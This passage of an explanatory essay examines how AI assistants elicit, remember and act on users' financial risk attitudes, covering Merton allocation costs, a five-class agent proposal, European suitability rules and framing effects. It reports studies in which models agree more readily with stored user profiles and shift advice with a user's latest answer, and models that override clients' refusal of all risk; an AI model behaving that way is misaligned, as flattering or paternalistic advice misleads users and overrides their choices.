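Storing a label makes this kind of spillover more likely, because the label stays available in every later conversation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a benchmark for leaks of personal information from one domain into another. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant can avoid using personal details that are irrelevant or out of date. It should not, for example, turn a question about buying a car into a lecture on the user's upcoming presentation. An assistant could similarly misapply a remark about retirement savings to a holiday booking.

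Memory may also make a model too agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with users more readily when they had a stored user profile, although Llama 4 Scout did not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that a model's tendency to adopt a user's perspective depends on whether it can infer that perspective. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model wrongly confirms something that isn't in its memory. For example, an assistant whose only record is "I'm cautious" might agree with a user who writes "you know I've always been comfortable with big swings."

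These studies concern agreement in general, but the test with scripted clients comes close to measuring it for risk attitudes. The models had both the client's previous answer and the new one, and when they advised immediately, they followed the new one. A one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points, with everything else about the client unchanged. An assistant that behaved this way would change its advice with the user's latest mood.

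If the assistant stores the user's mood, the record can outlast the loss that caused it. Suppose the user whose account has fallen to $9,000 asks for the long shot, and the assistant changes the profile from "cautious" to "high risk tolerance". Two months later the account is back at $10,000 and the user has no loss to recover, but the label remains. If the new label is one level bolder than the old one and the assistant responds like the models in that test, about $3,350 of the account will move into stocks because of the earlier loss.

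A fuller note would preserve the explanation: "Asked for a bet that could win back $1,000 when the account was down from $10,000 to $9,000." The assistant could later see that the user answered after a loss and compare this answer with those given at other times. With only the label, it would have to ask the user again.

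## Acting for a user whose risk attitude is uncertain

An assistant often has to act before it knows whether an answer came from the user's attitude or from the wording of the question. How much checking this justifies depends on what a wrong profile would cost. Robert Merton's standard rule for dividing an account between stocks and cash gives a rough idea:

share in stocks = excess return / (ρ × variance).

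The excess return is how much more stocks earn than cash in an average year, and the variance is the square of their volatility. A volatility of 18 percent gives a variance of 0.0324. If the excess return is 5 percent, a user with ρ = 2 should hold 77 percent in stocks, and a user with ρ = 5 should hold 31 percent.

Wording alone can produce a larger gap. Asking the user with $8,800 left how much they could stand to lose implied a ρ of 3.3, which gives 47 percent. Reminding the same user of the 12 percent fall implied a negative ρ. The rule then fails, because someone who likes risk and expects to profit from it would borrow as much as they could.

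The same theory puts a price on the mistake. Holding a share w in stocks is worth about as much to the user as a sure extra return of

w × excess return − ½ × ρ × variance × w²

a year. The cost of a wrong share is the difference between this value and the value of the best share. On a $10,000 account it comes to:

| Share in stocks | Yearly cost if ρ is 2 | Yearly cost if ρ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all cash) | $193 | $77 |
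| 31% | $69 | $0 |
| 44% | $35 | $14 |
| 77% | $0 | $174 |

Treating a cautious user as bold costs two and a half times as much as the opposite mistake. If the assistant thinks both values of ρ are equally likely, putting 44 percent in stocks has the lowest average cost, about $25 a year. The rule gives the same share for the average ρ of 3.5, and this share is lower than 54 percent, the midpoint between 31 and 77. Uncertainty therefore justifies some extra caution, but not leaving everything in cash, which would cost $135 a year on average.

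These figures are based on the assumptions that the account is the user's only wealth and that the excess return is known to be 5 percent. If the excess return were 4 percent, the right share at ρ = 2 would be 62 percent, so there is little point in estimating ρ to two decimal places.

### Copying the user or limiting the choice

An agent that takes risks for someone can be a proxy agent, which copies the user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues picture the tools as a menu for the user to choose from, like this set of portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results going back to 1970:

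| Portfolio | Stocks | Average yearly return | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% |

Mistaking a ρ of 5 for a ρ of 2 is roughly the same as giving a user the aggressive portfolio instead of the conservative one.

Which kind of agent is better depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters. Suppose a cautious client learns that an adviser made a wild bet with their retirement savings and won. If the client was cautious only to make sure they ended up with enough money, they have lost nothing. But some people also object to the risk itself, and the adviser has failed them despite the profit. A proxy agent makes the most sense for them.

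Developers have many options between copying each user's risk attitude and applying the same one to everyone. A developer could copy the user's attitude but rule out extremes, such as putting all of someone's savings into lottery tickets. It could also start every user at a default and adjust it only partway toward their own attitude, or set a different level of caution for each kind of task. Some limits protect other people. For example, a self-driving car that copied its passenger's strong aversion to being late might drive 30 mph over the speed limit.

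Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards off-the-shelf tools because users' attitudes are hard to measure and limits protect users and the public. Limits also protect developers from lawsuits and bad publicity, and one developer, OpenAI, funded the work. Developers' interests alone don't give users a reason to want less control.

### A rating and five classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against calibrating agents on hypothetical gambles. Users' answers vary with the stakes and the question format, so a model that fits the answers closely will also fit these effects and predict poorly. Long lists of gambles are tiring too, so users may give up halfway.

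This is a strong case against relying on one price list. It is a weaker case against using gambles in general, because the adaptive questions in DOSE produced more stable estimates than ordinary price lists did. Framing could still distort those estimates, but it could also distort the self-rating that Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer.

Their proposal starts with the general risk question. The developer sorts the 0 to 10 ratings into five classes and builds an agent for each. Experts, or data on past outcomes, then label the possible actions in each domain from extremely safe to extremely risky, and each agent takes the actions that match its class. For catching an international flight, the example looks like this:

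| Rating | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Finally, the agent applies what it learns from the user's choices and feedback only to the domain they came from. A user who keeps choosing short layovers would get riskier flight bookings but the same investments as before. This should prevent the spillover between domains that a general "risk averse" label can cause. However, the agent has little information about the user in each new domain, and someone has to set the boundaries between domains, such as whether travel insurance counts as travel or finance.

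The hours in the table are illustrative. Nobody measured when people with a rating of 2 get to the airport or asked whether they would like an agent that got them there four hours early. A bold person might also leave very early because traffic is unpredictable or the flight is the last one before a wedding.

A self-rating also has no unit. Benjamin and colleagues say the same of the assessments financial advisers use, which typically rank a client against other people but have no clear relationship to a quantity such as ρ. They note that a ranking would be enough if researchers knew how ρ is distributed in the population. For a user whose self-rating is lower than 80 percent of people's, an assistant could then use a ρ higher than 80 percent of people's. But this works only if ranking people by self-rating and by ρ gives nearly the same order, and self-ratings correlate at only about 0.1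 with choices between gambles.

The boundaries between classes also depend on the developer's judgement. Bakshi and colleagues used data on 171 people who rated their willingness to take financial risks, and more than half of the ratings were between 0 and 2. If the class labels are meaningful, the agent for "average" caution would take more risk than most people in that group wanted. In one part of the data, a third of people changed their rating by two points or more when they answered again six months later. A two-point change always puts a person in a different class, except when it is between 4 and 6.

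Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that developers could test each travel agent and publish the percentage of flights it misses and the average time its users spend in airports. A user could then choose between missing one flight in 50 and waiting an extra hour each time, without having to decide whether they are a 3 or a 4 on a scale with no unit.

In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) try to avoid both self-ratings and fixed menus. Their automated adviser recommends an investment based on its current estimate of the client's risk aversion. The client scores the recommendation and says whether it was too bold or too cautious, and the adviser updates its estimate and tries again. The adviser treats the score as the probability that the client would accept the recommendation. In their model, the client's ideal distribution of recommendations differs from the adviser's only because of risk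 aversion, so an error-free score and the direction (too bold or too cautious) are enough to identify the client's risk aversion. With noisy scores, the probability of an acceptable recommendation approaches one as the exchanges continue.

These are mathematical results for a client with one fixed parameter. Wang and Wong suggest describing each investment by its possible gains and losses, which requires choosing a reference point. Repeated scoring therefore has the same weakness as asking every question in one frame.

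### What the rules require of human advisers

European law requires advisers to check separately several things that an assistant might try to cover with one profile. According to PwC, an adviser has to check that an investment fits the client's objectives and risk tolerance, that the client can financially bear the risk, and that the client has the knowledge and experience to understand it.

The ability to bear losses works best as an upper limit on risk. Suppose a user has $10,000 and will need $9,000 of it for tuition in the spring. If stocks could halve in value before then, at most 20 percent of the account can be in stocks, even if the user's ρ is 2 and Merton's rule gives 77 percent. A tuition bill is also much less sensitive to wording than a risk attitude, so the assistant can enforce this limit while still unsure about the rest of the profile.

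The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives more detailed advice in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Firms should pay attention to the layout and order of their questions, and avoid asking about several things at once. If a client's answers contradict each other, as when a cautious client has very ambitious goals, the firm should contact the client to resolve the contradiction. An online questionnaire can alert clients to inconsistent answers and suggest that they reconsider. The firm remains responsible for the assessment even if it has the client confirm that a product is suitable.

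ESMA also tells firms to avoid self-assessment of risk tolerance, which conflicts with the five-class proposal. It says firms should ask clients how large a loss they would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable taking risk. The answer is a measurable amount, but the question mentions only losses and encourages clients to measure them from their current balance. For the user with $8,800, a similar question produced the most cautious of the three answers. An assistant could ask what loss the user would accept and what gain they would give up to avoid it, and keep the self-rating as separate evidence.

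Britain inherited much the same structure. The Financial Conduct Authority's handbook site hosts a 2018 version of the guidelines, in which ESMA describes a stronger duty to consider both risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to consider a customer's investment profile, including financial situation and risk tolerance. The commission's guide for investors defines risk tolerance as both the ability and the willingness to lose money, which the European test treats separately.

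The European rules nearly changed this year. Under a deal from December 2025, advisers would have had to consider a client's ability to bear full or partial losses (European Parliament, *EU strategy for retail investors*). National ambassadors approved the final text in June (Roux, 2026, *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). In November, however, Parliament unexpectedly voted down new protection rules for small investors, apparently the same package, because members thought they involved too much bureaucracy and too little protection (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Kapitalmärkte*). Respondents to a recent ESMA review had already complained that suitability assessments can be burdensome for simple products and digital sales (The Brussels Times, *EU watchdog targets retail investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees*).

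Rules about collecting information don't guarantee that advisers use it well. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, and another study in which automated advisers turned short questionnaires into very different portfolios. Language models have the opposite fault from the human advisers and vary their recommendations too much. When Bakshi and colleagues assigned each of 100 households every rating from 0 to 10, the recommended share of stocks rose by 48 to 72 percentage points across the scale, depending on the model. Real households' holdings suggested a rise of about 11 points. At a rating of 0, two of the models recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age or wealth. Real households are slow to change their investments, so their holdings aren't the correct answer either.

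*A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) describes an automated adviser that fits a utility function to users' choices between pairs of options, and reports that some users' answers were too contradictory to fit easily. Commercial interests can also distort the process. According to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), automated advisers often favour their own company's funds, and the questions they ask new clients may be designed to sell premium services.

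An assistant may also fall outside these rules, which cover investment advice and portfolio management. Robinhood, for example, maintains that hosting a customer's trading agent is not advice.

### People deciding for others

Having a human professional approve an agent's risky decisions might be safer. Some earlier experiments found that people are less loss averse when they decide for someone else, possibly because they feel less emotion about the outcome. If so, a reviewer might be less influenced by whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses.

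*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments on whether people take different risks for others than for themselves. The 1,337 participants, all in Norway, included 271 financial advisers and several hundred managers at a hospital and a local government. The advisers faced a pension decision modelled on the disease problem, some for themselves and some for a client. Each adviser answered both a gain version and a loss version, in random order. The other groups faced decisions about layoffs or salary negotiations.

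In all four experiments, people took more risk in the loss version. Deciding for someone else did not consistently change their choices or how strongly the frame affected them. The decisions were hypothetical, and the experiment with advisers could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Deciding for others may therefore have a small benefit, but a human reviewer would still need a balanced description of the decision.

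Mayiwar cites research in which people trusted leaders more when the leaders responded to framing. A user might similarly prefer an assistant that shares their alarm about a loss, so a developer can't use trust ratings to check whether the assistant has corrected for the frame.

### Acting on conflicting answers

If a user's answers in the gain and loss frames conflict and the assistant must still act, one option is to choose only what would be acceptable under both answers. Suppose the gain questions imply a ρ of 5 and the loss questions a ρ of 2, and the assistant counts a portfolio as acceptable if it is within 0.3 percentage points a year of the best one for that ρ. For ρ = 5, that allows 12 to 50 percent in stocks, and for ρ = 2, it allows 47 percent or more. A portfolio with 47 to 50 percent in stocks is therefore acceptable under both.

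With a tolerance of 0.2 points, nothing passes, so the assistant's fallback determines the outcome. If the fallback is to leave new deposits in cash, a user with ρ = 2 loses $193 a year on every $10,000. The rule works better for optional bets like the $200 long shot. If the user wants that bet only when the question mentions the missing $1,000, an agent working overnight can skip it with little loss to the user.

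The assistant can also ask again, especially before a large or irreversible step. The portfolio figures put an upper limit on the value of an answer. When ρ is equally likely to be 2 or 5, knowing which it is would save about $25 a year on a $10,000 account, little more than a dollar on a $500 account, and about $500 on a $200,000 pension. An assistant should therefore interrupt the user about the pension but not about the $500 account. It should ask at lower stakes about steps the user can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, because it can't correct them later.

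Each extra question takes time, and frequent confirmations can lead users to judge each trade in isolation. Users also need enough time to answer. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an Uber test car that alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. They warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last second. A trading agent that sends a request at 3 a.m. and treats silence as consent would also give users too little time to answer.

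When the assistant does ask, it can show the outcomes in both frames. For the long shot, it could write, "Nine times in ten you end up with $8,800, which is $200 less than now and $1,200 below your starting balance. One time in ten you get back to $10,000, which is $1,000 more than now." An assistant also chooses a frame when it shows only one-year losses or only ten-year growth. American rules for workplace retirement plans require returns to be shown over one, five and ten years, in a format that makes the options easy to compare.

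Some users will skip a fuller description because it is longer. It may not remove the framing effect even for those who read it, since the Norwegian professionals answered both versions and still took more risk in the loss version. But they saw the versions one after the other, and seeing them side by side might help more.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the assistant should say how likely it was, as in "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening", and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This is better than asking whether the user is satisfied, because it separates the decision from the luck. The assistant should also ask after some good results, because otherwise it will only question people who have just lost something.

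Risk profiles can also become outdated. ESMA wants firms to review client information regularly, more often for clients with riskier profiles and after events such as retirement, and to tell clients when new answers change their profile. It also suggests checking for profiles that change too often, or just before a recommended purchase, in case the firm has encouraged the client to change their profile to qualify for a product. The same check would flag a user whose profile changes to "high risk tolerance" the day before they ask for a high-risk option.

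A user's answers about risk should expire on a fixed schedule, not in response to market movements, so that answers given just after a loss don't replace those from calmer periods. If the user doesn't reply when their answers expire, the assistant would do better to keep the existing portfolio, take no new risks and remind them, because selling their investments would be a large action based on no new information.

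The remaining option is to err toward caution. Buchak argues that someone deciding for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but can get the seatbelts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without seatbelts.

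Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a loss but ignores the harm of a missed gain. A bold client whose adviser is cautious has lost a chance at something they value, and treating that as less important is itself a risk-averse judgement. The portfolio figures support a middle position. On those figures, holding 44 percent in stocks is better than holding the 54 percent midpoint, but dropping to 31 percent, as if the user certainly had the more cautious attitude, raises the average cost from $25 to $35 a year.

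It also isn't always clear which choice is cautious. A user who avoids every short-term loss may reach retirement with too little money, and someone worried about retirement wouldn't consider that safe. The assistant has to know what the user is trying to avoid before it can be careful on their behalf.

Caution becomes paternalism when the assistant overrides a choice for the user's own good and without their consent. Raising the stock share of clients who refused all risk, as the models did after a warning about unreliable answers, is paternalistic too. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, a human adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. Whether an assistant can likewise decline depends on what else the user can do. A refusal delays someone who can place the $200 bet in another app by a few minutes, but it takes the choice away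 from someone who can only access their pension through the assistant.
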